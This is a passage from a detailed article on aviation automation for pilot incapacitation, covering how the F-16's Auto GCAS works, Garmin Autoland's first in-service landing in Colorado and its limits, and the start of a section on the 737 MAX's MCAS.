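Auto GCAS does not examine the pilot. It has no camera or heart monitor, and its trigger is a predicted collision. It therefore never has to tell a resting pilot from an unconscious one. The software repeats the following steps throughout the flight:

1. It establishes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation system.
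2. It looks up the terrain in a digital map stored on board and adds a safety buffer to the height of the ground.
3. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the escape manoeuvre began now.
4. If that path clears the buffered terrain, the software does nothing.
5. If the path touches the buffered terrain, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.
6. Once the aircraft is going to clear the ground, the software ends the manoeuvre and returns control.

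The third step is the most important because it tests the escape route rather than the aircraft's present course. A pilot can dive straight at a hillside without interference as long as a 5g pull-up would still clear it. A system that reacted whenever the present course met the ground would interrupt every practice bombing run.

The aircraft has to roll upright before it pulls up, because pulling back on the controls while upside down would steer it into the ground. The F-16's system uses only this manoeuvre, although a computer could work out a better escape for each situation. Engineers can check a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and Hobbs and colleagues add that pilots trusted it more because it matched their training.

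### The latest moment to act

A simplified calculation shows how late the software can wait. It assumes flat ground, constant speed, one second to roll level while the aircraft continues straight down its path, and a full pull-up immediately afterwards. It leaves out the safety buffer. In a 5g pull-up the wings push with five times the aircraft's weight and gravity takes back about one, so roughly 4g is left to bend the path upwards. The height the aircraft needs is then

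h = V × t × sin γ + V² × (1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1) × g),

where V is the speed, t the time spent rolling, γ the dive angle, n the pull-up in g, and g the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second the height lost during the pull-up.

| Speed | Dive angle | Pull-up | Lost in roll | Lost in pull-up | Latest height to act | Time left before impact |
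|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 5g | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m | 2.4 s |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 5g | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m | 3.9 s |
| 300 m/s | 30° | 5g | 150 m | 307 m | 457 m | 3.0 s |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 2.5g | 100 m | 364 m | 464 m | 4.6 s |

Doubling the dive angle from 30 to 60 degrees nearly triples the height needed to recover. The height lost in the pull-up grows with the square of the speed. Halving the pull-up from 5g to 2.5g more than doubles that loss, because 1g offsets gravity and only 1.5g is left to curve the flight path upward.

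For the Arizona dive, AviationSafetyX Wiki's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives a speed of 652 knots (335 metres per second) and a dive angle of almost 55 degrees when the system took over at 8,760 feet. The formula then gives an altitude loss of about 1,500 metres (4,900 feet), so recovery must begin at least 5.4 seconds before impact, and a pilot who has just fainted will usually be unconscious for longer than that.

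### Do no harm first

The designers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. Putting collision prevention last also makes sense because pilots are rarely unfit to fly.

"Do no harm" mostly defines when the software must stay passive. It must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to complete the manoeuvre, or when the wing's angle to the oncoming air is already so steep that pulling harder could cause a loss of control. This also applies if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation system that misreports which way is up, causing the software to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Monitoring software therefore checks that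 each component is still sending signals and that the values are plausible. When the data are doubtful, the designers accept a missed activation to avoid a harmful one.

The system must not activate during landings, must notify the pilot when a manoeuvre starts and ends, and must record data on each manoeuvre. The pilot can switch the system off, interrupt a recovery or start one manually. The system has two levels of protection. The "norm" level has buffers large enough for most flying, while "min" has smaller buffers and gives less protection, for pilots who are deliberately flying very low.

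A disoriented pilot, unlike an unconscious one, might override a correct recovery, because it can feel like a fault to someone who believes the aircraft is already level. The designers accepted this risk, and the risk that a pilot who meant to crash would turn the system off, in exchange for pilots' willingness to fly with it. Hobbs and colleagues name the off switch as an important source of pilots' trust in the system.

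### How late is late enough?

To avoid interfering, the system has to act later than a fit pilot would. In 1995 researchers measured how long pilots wait by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run the pilots rated the timing, their own anxiety and the aggressiveness of the manoeuvre. The researchers expressed the results as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. They set the threshold for nuisance activations at 1.5 seconds. With less time than that remaining, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so an activation does not count as a nuisance.

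In the first row of the table, the aircraft descends 100 metres each second. The system should therefore wait until the aircraft is below about 387 metres, when 1.5 seconds are left, but must act before it reaches 237 metres. Errors in the map, the navigation and the aircraft's predicted performance must all fit within those 150 metres. A map that puts the ground 50 metres too low uses up a third of that margin.

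The late trigger keeps false activations rare because healthy pilots are hardly ever 1.5 seconds from an unavoidable crash. They often leave the controls alone, so a timer based on inactivity can mistake them for incapacitated pilots. Fit and unfit pilots barely overlap when measured by the time left to avoid a crash, but waiting so long to act leaves no time for a second attempt.

Low flying is the hardest test for the system because fit pilots are then close to the ground on purpose. When engineers adapted the system to the newer F-35, they tested it on low-level flights through West Virginia in June 2019 to confirm that it gave no false collision warnings, according to NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy*.

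One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, meaning a pull-up with no collision ahead, would probably make pilots turn the system off. NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the system, told Space Daily that early opposition came from the fighter community itself. *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (Cremedas, 2022) quotes Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, on how pilots' attitudes changed over 18 years. Pilots used to tell him "I don't like the computer flying my airplane", but later they spoke of friends who would probably be alive if their aircraft had carried the system, and they asked when their own aircraft would get it. Ruddell had argued for the system, so his account is not a neutral survey of pilots' opinions.

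### The record so far

The most recent public figure comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. On 2 December 2026 Tal Galaor, head of its Israeli division, said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In November 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 15 people, 11 F-16s and three F-22s, a larger fighter with its own version of the software. The Aviationist cites another Air Force figure from 2022, of 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

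The counts differ partly because someone has to judge what would have happened without the system. Lockheed Martin regards only one of the three F-22 events as a definite save. The EurAsian Times attributes the disagreement to differences in the available data and the software versions. Other cases are clearer, such as those of two pilots who fainted near the Nevada Test and Training Range. The system took over at 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but Futurism reports that the Safety Center told reporters their own actions would have come too late.

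Still, the record is good. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) cites an early projection that the system would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the remaining life of the fleet. The system passed both figures within about eight years. The F-16 total has barely changed since 2022, however, and it is unclear whether there have been fewer close calls or nobody has updated the figure. These totals count only saves. A full assessment would also need the number of false activations, which the Air Force should be able to work out because the system records every manoeuvre.

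Most of the rescued pilots were probably awake. The Aviationist reports that disorientation was the most common cause of the dives that triggered the system. A device that activated only on evidence of unconsciousness would not have intervened in those cases.

### Crashes it did not prevent

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such crashes cause three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Many of the losses that people cite in the system's favour happened because the aircraft lacked it. Major Aaron George, a test pilot, and the photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 in a jet without the system, and Air Force Reserve Command quotes a later commander of George's squadron as saying that a fly-up could have saved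 them.

Fitting the system to older F-16s can take years. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, and the software needs digital ones, so engineers had to develop a hybrid flight control computer and rewire each aircraft. Taiwan's air force asked for the system after a fatal crash in 2018. While it waited, two more of its F-16 pilots died after fainting under high g, in 2020 and 2022. In January 2026 the defence minister promised that installation would begin by the end of that year and finish by the end of 2027.

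He was speaking two days after another loss, which the system might not have prevented. On the night of 6 January, Captain Hsin Po-yi reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. He radioed that he was ejecting, and the aircraft disappeared off the east coast, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS takes its data from the same computer and would not have worked either.

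A crash in Michigan in December 2020 raises a similar difficulty. Captain Durwood Jones was flying at night in bad weather when his F-16 lost its satellite position data. He tried to realign the navigation system in flight, became disoriented and hit the ground, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha* and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation*. Regardless of what equipment that aircraft carried, a system that compares position with a map is least dependable when the position is uncertain. One fault can therefore mislead the pilot and disable the safeguard, much as lost cabin pressure can disable two pilots at once. Independent navigation sources would help, but they add weight, cost and more parts that can give conflicting readings.

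### Other fighters and larger aircraft

The F-35 began to receive Auto GCAS in July 2019, seven years earlier than planned, according to Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated into First F-35s* (2019). The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of the fleet. The U.S. Navy has been slower to adopt automatic recovery. Its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets had a system that warned of terrain and showed the pilot how to avoid it, but the pilot had to fly the escape manoeuvre. An automatic version could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades, according to Navy budget documents quoted by Aviation Week. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) reports that the Navy had tested automatic recovery on its older Hornets by April 2026. The Navy now plans to install Auto GCAS on the Super Hornets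 too, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

A transport aircraft cannot pull 5g. The 2.5g pull-up in the last row of the table is closer to what its structure allows. A transport aircraft also rolls more slowly. If the roll takes three seconds instead of one, the lowest height at which the software can act rises from 464 to 664 metres, almost three times the fighter's figure for the same dive. The software must then act earlier, at heights and distances where a fit crew approaching an airport among mountains may be flying normally. The F-16 system works because fit and unfit pilots are flying differently by the time it must act, and in a transport aircraft that difference is much smaller.

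A heavy aircraft may also be unable to climb over the ridge in front of it, however early it starts. Hobbs and colleagues write that experimental designs for cargo aircraft therefore consider three or more escape manoeuvres. A natural set would be a climb straight ahead and a climbing turn to either side. The software can wait while any of these remains possible, and flies the last one just before it becomes impossible. Having more options lets the software intervene later, which partly offsets the aircraft's weaker pull-up, but it also gives engineers more manoeuvres to verify and makes the aircraft less predictable for the crew.

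NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* argues that the technology deserves serious consideration for airliners, and reports that engineers see no reason why airliners could not use a similar system. It also notes that pilots insist on final authority over their aircraft. In an airliner, unlike a fighter, a sudden pull-up could injure anyone in the cabin who is not strapped in.

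Even a perfect version of Auto GCAS would have done little for Helios 522. The autopilot kept that aircraft well above the terrain, so the software would not have activated until the fuel ran out. Without engine power, an aircraft loses speed when it pulls up and soon has too little left to keep doing so. Auto GCAS depends on a pilot who wakes up within seconds and flies home, so if the pilot does not wake, something else has to land the aircraft.

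## Garmin Autoland and the Colorado landing of December 2025

Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, is the first approved system that can land an aircraft after its pilot collapses. It is fitted to light aircraft and small business jets, many of which fly with one pilot. The Air Current, an aviation news service, traces the idea to an accident much like Helios 522. In October 1999 a Learjet lost cabin pressure, flew on for nearly four hours while its pilots failed to answer the radio, and crashed in South Dakota, killing the golfer Payne Stewart and five others. By about 2011 Garmin had most of the parts, including digital autopilots and synthetic speech, and began to combine them. Flight tests started in 2014, followed by the first fully automatic landing in early 2016, and regulators approved the system in 2020.

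### From the button to the runway

Anyone aboard can start Autoland by pressing a button. The button is on the ceiling of the Cirrus Vision Jet and at the top of the instrument panel in the Piper M600 (Franklin, 2021, *Emergency Autoland*, an article for the European regulator EASA). In the King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, a hinged clear guard covers the button to prevent accidental presses, according to King Air Magazine.

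The system can also start by itself. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots and controllers, lists three conditions:

- **Lost cabin pressure.** A separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, first turns the aircraft 90 degrees to the left and descends to 15,000 feet, unless the manufacturer has set other values. If nobody has cancelled the descent by then, Autoland follows.
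- **Unstable flight.** The autopilot levels the aircraft, and Autoland starts if the autopilot stays in that mode too long.
- **Inactivity.** Autoland starts if the pilot has not used the controls for a set time.

Before acting on inactivity, the system displays a prompt to check that the pilot is alert, which the pilot can answer by pressing a key. The manufacturer sets the time limit and can choose different limits for day and night, according to IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper by the international federation of air traffic controllers. The prompt is a slower version of the locomotive driver's vigilance button, and a half-asleep pilot could presumably defeat it in the same way. The pressure trigger is better because thin air is dangerous whatever the pilot is doing, so the descent can begin without any evidence about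 the pilot.

A fit pilot then has time to object. The British notice gives a delay of up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, and two minutes after an automatic start. If nobody cancels, the sequence is as follows:

1. The transponder, which identifies the aircraft on controllers' radar, switches to the emergency code 7700. A synthetic voice transmits a mayday call on the pilot's last frequency, and a satellite message notifies Garmin.
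2. The aircraft flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain or obstacles are close. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* explains that this gives controllers time to move other traffic.
3. The software selects an airport and a runway, and the voice transmits both with an estimated landing time.
4. The aircraft flies there, avoiding known terrain and severe weather. If it arrives too high, it circles down.
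5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear and follows a satellite-guided approach. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures the remaining height, and the software raises the nose for touchdown.
6. The aircraft brakes along the runway's centreline to a stop. On some types the software also shuts down the engines, so that people can leave safely.

The software looks for an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within fuel range if that is shorter. It compares runway length and width, wind, rain and terrain, using weather reports from a data link. The airport must have a published satellite approach. The software is more likely to choose an airport with a control tower, and unlikely to choose one that handles more than 15 million passengers a year or one with an unusually steep approach, such as London City. Garmin wanted an explainable selection method, and The Air Current describes Autoland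 as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same result. It is therefore rule-based in the sense defined earlier, and an investigator should be able to reconstruct why it chose a particular runway.

There may be no suitable airport in range over an ocean or a remote region. The aircraft then continues straight ahead, climbing if necessary, while the voice announces every five minutes that the system is searching for a destination.

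### What passengers see and how a pilot cancels

Within 15 seconds of activation, Franklin writes, the cockpit screens show simple information about the route, the airport and the time to landing. Occupants also get pictures, videos and a voice in their headsets during the flight. The controls move by themselves, and people in the front seats must keep their hands and feet off them, especially the rudder pedals. A passenger with a headset can follow touchscreen prompts to speak to controllers on 121.5 MHz, the international emergency frequency, which pilots call "guard". The automated messages pause while the passenger speaks and for at least 30 seconds afterwards.

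Garmin designed Autoland for people who cannot fly. Phil Straub, who heads its aviation division, told The Air Current that the company did not want "frantic passengers trying to do things they shouldn't do". The touchscreen keeps passengers' hands away from the controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

A pilot who recovers can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing that button or the autopilot key once. According to 50skyshades' *FAA certification for Garmin Autoland on general aviation aircraft achieved*, the display confirms the cancellation and shows passengers how to restart the system in case someone cancelled it by accident.

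Pilots use the disconnect button routinely, so a fit pilot needs almost no training to take back control. Because Autoland is so easy to cancel, it is no defence against a deliberate attack.

### Why regulators accepted a lower standard

Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades. Their systems, known as Category III, need two or three of each critical component and use guidance equipment at specially qualified airports. The safety target for airliners is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Straub said that starting from that standard would have put Autoland out of reach for much of the light-aircraft fleet, which often uses smaller airports.

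Garmin therefore argued for a lower standard, on the grounds that an aircraft that has lost its only pilot will probably crash anyway. The FAA and EASA generally agreed but still required extensive flight tests and an analysis of how the system could fail. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements had been relaxed.

The argument is sound for the case it describes. With a hypothetical crash rate of one landing in a hundred, Autoland would raise the survival chances of passengers whose pilot had died from almost zero to 99 per cent. But if a fit crew crashed on one landing in a million, giving Autoland control would make a crash ten thousand times as likely.

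The FAA-approved manual supplement for the King Air B200 therefore restricts Autoland to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation". The FAA adds that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use it. The first aircraft to land using Autoland in service had two conscious pilots aboard.

### The flight of N479BR

The aircraft was N479BR, a King Air B200 built in 1984. A workshop in Missouri had installed Autoland in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. On 20 December, the charter company Buffalo River Aviation was flying it from Aspen, in the Rocky Mountains, with two pilots and no passengers.

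Most of the times below come from *King Air autolands in Colorado* by AOPA, the American pilots' association, which combined tracking data with a recording of the tower frequency at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The time of the emergency code comes from flight-tracking hobbyists quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, and the landing time of 2:19 comes from heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

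| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:43 p.m. | The King Air takes off from Aspen. |
| Before about 2:00 | It loses cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft turns north-east and descends to 18,000 feet. |
| About 2:00 | The transponder sends code 7700. |
| 2:05 | The aircraft is level at 18,000 feet over high ground, about 25 nautical miles from the airport. The tower controller tells another pilot to stay out of the airspace. |
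| Within a minute | The controller describes the King Air as "nordo", meaning that it has no working radio. |
| About 2:10 | The synthetic voice comes on the tower frequency and announces a landing on runway 30R in 19 minutes. |
| About 2:18 | The controller clears the King Air to land on any runway, "if you can hear me". |
| 2:19 or 2:20 | The aircraft lands and stops on the runway. |

The aircraft levelled off 3,000 feet above Garmin's default height for an emergency descent. A manufacturer's setting or the mountains below could explain this, but the reason is not clear.

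The announced landing time is more troubling. Nineteen minutes from 2:10 is 2:29, but the aircraft was on the ground by 2:20. Either the recording's timing is off by several minutes, or the software overestimated the remaining flight time by a factor of about two. A controller who relied on such an estimate might let another aircraft land first and still have the runway occupied when the King Air was on final approach. In this case, the controller had closed the airport by the time the King Air was two miles out.

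The two professional pilots used the radio, but the tower did not hear them. Autoland's touchscreen, which was designed to keep passengers from making mistakes, had cut them off from the tower. In AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just taken off from the airport, said he heard the automated messages on the guard frequency. Then he heard a man who seemed to be speaking through an oxygen mask report that they had lost cabin pressure. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster who was also flying nearby, recorded one of the crew saying that they could talk only on guard, and another voice telling them that Autoland would not let them change frequency unless they cancelled it.

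Two people with backpacks climbed out as the fire engines arrived, with the propellers still turning slowly. Nobody needed treatment. The next day a crew flew the aircraft to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough for people to manage without cabin pressure. The low altitude fits the operator's account of a pressurisation fault but does not prove it.

### Who activated it?

The first reports disagreed about whether the crew activated Autoland or it engaged automatically. A summary attached to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* states that the crew deliberately activated it, but the article itself reports that the pilots allowed the system to keep control. Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said that the descent mode and Autoland "automatically engaged exactly as designed" when the cabin pressure fell too low, and that the pilots then decided not to cancel.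 Flightradar24's *Garmin Emergency Autoland deployed for the first time* gives the same sequence.

Townsley's version is probably right. It matches Garmin's design, and the AVweb summary seems to be a careless shortening of the same statement. But Townsley's version comes from the company whose pilots' conduct was in question. The FAA said only that the system was activated after the pilot lost contact with controllers, and that it was investigating. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said it was collecting information to determine whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published a finding since. Data stored in the aircraft might show whether anyone pressed the button.

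### "Pilot incapacitation"

Autoland's synthetic voice repeated all the way to the runway that the pilot was incapacitated, but the system has no sensor that could establish this. The statement is part of a fixed message that Autoland would transmit even if a child had pressed the button. The software inserts the aircraft's registration and position, the airport, the runway and the time remaining.

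The avionics had detected a loss of cabin pressure and no cancellation. The lack of a cancellation was poor evidence of incapacitation in this case, because the two pilots were fit and had decided not to cancel. The event counts as a false activation, although the danger was real and the pilots would probably have flown the same descent themselves.

ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, based on the mistaken automated broadcast, and was later corrected. IFATCA's April 2026 paper states that autonomous emergency features have already saved lives, and cites an early report of this landing as its source. If researchers counted incapacitations from such broadcasts, they would wrongly include N479BR.

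A more accurate message would report that an automatic landing system has control, cabin pressure is low and no pilot has responded. The blunter wording has some merit, because the British notice tells controllers and airports to assume a medical emergency, and sending an unnecessary ambulance does far less harm than failing to send a necessary one. But controllers also need to know whether anyone aboard can talk or taxi. If the tower had known that the crew was awake, it could have asked them to clear the runway after landing. Instead, the controller told other pilots to expect the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. A button marked "pilot conscious and monitoring" that changed the broadcast and unlocked the radios would have solved most of these problems.

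### Should the pilots have cancelled?

Townsley said the crew left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on the aircraft, and they did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. The system was also "all-or-nothing", so it could not fly the aircraft while the pilots handled the radio. Townsley invoked the American rule that lets a captain depart from any regulation as far as an emergency requires. That rule would cover the manual's restriction if leaving Autoland engaged was a reasonable response to the emergency.

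Leaving Autoland on was probably the better choice for the first few minutes. Pilots short of oxygen are poor judges of their own condition, as the Helios captain's radio calls showed, and a mask can leak. If one Autoland landing in a hundred ended in a crash (an invented figure), and an incapacitated crew without Autoland was certain to crash, then a crew that saw more than about a 1 per cent chance of passing out would do better to leave the system on. They could also watch it and take over if it did something unsafe.

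The case for leaving Autoland on weakened as the aircraft descended into thicker air. The pilots no longer needed their masks and could have cancelled Autoland, spoken to the tower and landed normally. A reader commenting on AvBrief's *New Recordings Include King Air Autoland Pilot Transmissions* wrote that they could have restarted it if they needed it again. An AvBrief commentary, *So Who's Really in Charge Here?*, called them "passengers by choice".

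Supervising Autoland was also difficult. The Air Current found that the manual supplement describes the system only in general terms and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing and circle for another attempt. Pilots who did not know this might have waited for it to do so. It is unclear whether any operator has trained its pilots to monitor the system. The Air Current expects that people would almost certainly have blamed the crew if the King Air had crashed, whether or not the crew had the information needed to supervise Autoland.

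Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, argues that automating every part of a task is generally safer than sharing it, because handovers between pilot and machine cause errors. Autoland is close to full automation when the pilot is unconscious, but the handover problems return once a conscious pilot is watching. Reliable Robotics, an American company developing an autopilot for all phases of ordinary flight, is taking the more expensive route of designing to the full safety standards and spending much of its time on how the pilot will follow and correct what the system does.

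Pilots once had a similar argument about the whole-aircraft parachute that Cirrus introduced in 1998. Some pilots were criticised by their peers for using it when they could probably have landed normally. Cirrus now credits the parachute with saving 270 lives, and its use has become ordinary. A pilot who fears criticism may wait too long, so a regulator has good reason not to punish crews who leave Autoland on in a real emergency. Routine landings are a different matter, because Autoland was approved on the assumption that it would rarely be used.

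### What Autoland cannot detect

A pilot approaching an airport looks out of the window and listens to the controller. Autoland does neither. The FAA and the UK Civil Aviation Authority list the consequences:

- The software has no information about other aircraft and cannot give way to them.
- It does not detect people, vehicles or aircraft on the runway, and will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked.
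- It will not change its route when a controller asks.
- It may land against the flow of traffic.
- It keeps out of prohibited areas but may cross restricted or danger areas and national borders.
- It receives no reports of how slippery the runway is.

Some of these gaps depend on the software version. The undated FAA overview, which describes the fleet of 2020, says that Autoland does not check official notices of closed runways. According to the British notice, by October 2024 newer versions read digital notices and avoided airports that were unambiguously closed, but not every aircraft had these versions.

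Sources disagree about whether an aircraft under Autoland can follow instructions from TCAS, a system on many aircraft that detects nearby traffic and may tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. IFATCA's paper states that it can, but relies on a trade magazine. The FAA states that TCAS is not linked to Autoland, and the British notice states that Autoland will not respond to it. The regulators are more credible, and controllers should in any case plan for Autoland not responding. If the Autoland aircraft does not move as instructed, TCAS may reverse its instruction to the other crew when a collision is only seconds away.

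Autoland may also not work after mechanical trouble or fuel exhaustion, or if a slumped body is blocking the controls. On Helios 522, the engines and flight controls worked until the fuel ran out, and Emergency Descent Mode would have activated during the climb unless the crew had cancelled it.

### When the satellite signal fails

Autoland depends on satellite navigation to find the airport, follow the approach and stay on the runway while braking. According to the FAA overview, if the signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight on and does not attempt to land until the signal returns. At 240 knots, a half-hour outage would carry it 120 nautical miles. If the signal never came back, the aircraft would presumably run out of fuel and crash, as Helios 522 did, though people on the ground would have had more warning.

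Satellite navigation signals are weak when they reach an aircraft, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). RNT Foundation's *UK warns aircraft about GNSS interference. Lists poss impacts* (2024) reproduces a British safety notice warning that interference can make a navigation display show inconsistent positions, set off false terrain warnings that may include commands to pull up, and degrade the traffic information from TCAS. A fit crew can recognise some of these errors and ask a controller for headings, but an unconscious crew cannot, and Autoland does not follow controllers' headings.

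Spoofing is in principle a worse threat than losing the signal, because software that detects no signal can at least postpone the landing. If the false position were plausible, the aircraft might line up with a point a mile to one side of the runway. The radio altimeter measures height above whatever is below, so it could still time the touchdown correctly over a field. There is no public information on how well Garmin's software would recognise a false signal, and no known case of spoofing during an Autoland flight.

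Category III landings avoid part of this risk by following a radio beam from the airport itself. Garmin gave up that independent source so that Autoland could use thousands of smaller runways, one of which may be the closest when a light aircraft's pilot collapses. This is a good trade for most flights, but less so where jamming is common. In those areas, a second way of fixing the position, such as a camera that recognises the runway, would be worth adding.

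### What controllers ask for

Autoland cannot detect other traffic or take instructions, so its safety depends on people outside the aircraft keeping other planes out of its way. In Colorado they did this well. The tower was already clearing the airspace about five minutes before Autoland's synthetic voice was heard on its frequency, so another control centre had presumably told it about the emergency. In CBS News' *Plane makes safe emergency landing in Colorado without a pilot's help*, a local flight instructor says controllers kept flights out for about an hour.

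IFATCA supports such systems but wants them to behave alike. ICAO has no standards for them, so each manufacturer decides how its system behaves. Garmin's emergency descent turns left by default, for example, while the automatic descent on the Airbus A350 may shift the aircraft to the right of its route. In its paper, IFATCA asks for standard radio phrases, international procedures, controller training and a clear statement of who is responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Advisory board members for a European research project have also discussed a special transponder code for incapacitated crews, because 7700 covers every kind of emergency.

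Radio communication is a weak point of Autoland. After the first calls, it transmits mainly on guard, the emergency frequency, until it nears the airport. IFATCA notes that controllers in many sectors are not required to monitor that frequency and sometimes cannot. A controller who misses a message cannot ask the machine to repeat it. The managers of SOLO, a European project on single-pilot airliners led by Airbus, have not planned a "say again" function for their system either. They say the aircraft will repeat its messages several times within a few minutes, which is a reasonable answer if the controller is listening on the right frequency.

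German and Spanish organisations ran simulations for SOLO at the end of 2025. The German team tried stopping other landings when the aircraft with the incapacitated crew was 25 nautical miles from the runway, and the Spanish team suggested 50. At 180 knots, these distances would close the runway for about 8 and 17 minutes before touchdown. Before heading for the airport, the simulated aircraft also followed a predictable section of route for seven minutes in cruise or three minutes near the destination. Garmin allows 25 seconds for this, in which an aircraft at 240 knots covers less than two miles.

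Controllers want more time, but they also want the aircraft on the ground. Their representatives told SOLO that the quickest route is best, since an aircraft that nobody can instruct disrupts traffic for as long as it flies. A sick pilot also needs the quickest landing. A few minutes of predictable flight would do little harm in cruise on a quiet day, but they could be fatal for someone whose heart has stopped. Sending the intended path as data to the controller's screen would help meet both needs, because controllers could move traffic without waiting for speech or delaying the turn.

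Nobody has yet settled who is responsible for separation from other traffic while an automated system flies the aircraft. IFATCA argues that controllers can keep other traffic clear but cannot be responsible for an aircraft that follows its own plan, especially if they have not been trained for it. The paper also acknowledges that the simulations were unrealistically perfect and that the real workload would be higher. Participants knew that an incapacitation was coming, whereas in Denver it came without warning on a Saturday.

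### The fleet in late 2026

Garmin announced in October 2026 that more than 2,500 aircraft carried Autoland, up from about 1,700 at the time of the Colorado landing. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) lists more than 15 models, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets, and *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* (Walsh, 2026) reports new business jet approvals that year. In September, American and European regulators approved Autoland for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). The FAA approved it for the Epic E1000 AX within days. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) describes activation buttons in several parts of the cabin, which passengers can reach without climbing past a collapsed pilot. Having more buttons also makes accidental activation more likely,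 so the cancellation period becomes more important.

Skyryse, a Californian company, plans to bring automatic emergency landing to helicopters. Helicopters don't need runways, but a system that lands one away from an airport has to find ground free of wires, trees and people, which a runway database can't help it do.

Daleo counts one recorded real-world activation of Autoland, the Colorado landing. As far as the public record shows, then, the system has never landed an aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated. This is not surprising. The fleet figures imply roughly 5,000 aircraft-years of service since 2020, or a million flight hours at an assumed 200 hours a year. At the airline rate of 0.45 incapacitations per million hours, that comes to about half a case. Private pilots may be older or less healthy than airline pilots, but even at several times that rate, a few years without a rescue would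 be little evidence of how well Autoland works.

The count of one excludes activations that ended before a landing. AVweb's *Mystery In-Flight Strike Leads To Autoland Activation* reports that an unidentified object struck the windshield of a Cirrus Vision Jet approaching Austin, Texas, on 14 September 2024. Autoland then activated twice without a command from the pilot. Preliminary data from the aircraft's maintenance computer, cited by IFATCA, show that each activation lasted ten seconds. The British notice gives ten seconds as the longest delay between a button press and Autoland taking control, so the software may never have taken the controls. The pilot, who was unhurt and busy with a damaged aircraft close to the ground, landed it himself.

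## The Boeing 737 MAX: automation that acted wrongly against a fit crew

False activations of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX led to two crashes that killed 346 people, although both crews were fit. The two unexplained Autoland activations over Texas, by contrast, did no harm. MCAS was entirely rule-based, and Boeing did not design it for incapacitated crews. It is relevant here because it moved the flight controls in response to a danger that did not exist, relied on a single sensor, and was hard to cancel in time.

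### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines tend to push the nose up, and the control column then feels lighter than American rules allow. According to the FAA's review of the aircraft (2020), this happens only outside normal flying, such as near a stall, when the angle becomes so steep that the wing loses lift.

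MCAS made the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust ("trim") the stabiliser so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. It worked as follows:

1. The software read the angle of attack from a vane on one side of the fuselage. There was a second vane on the other side, but the software did not compare the two.
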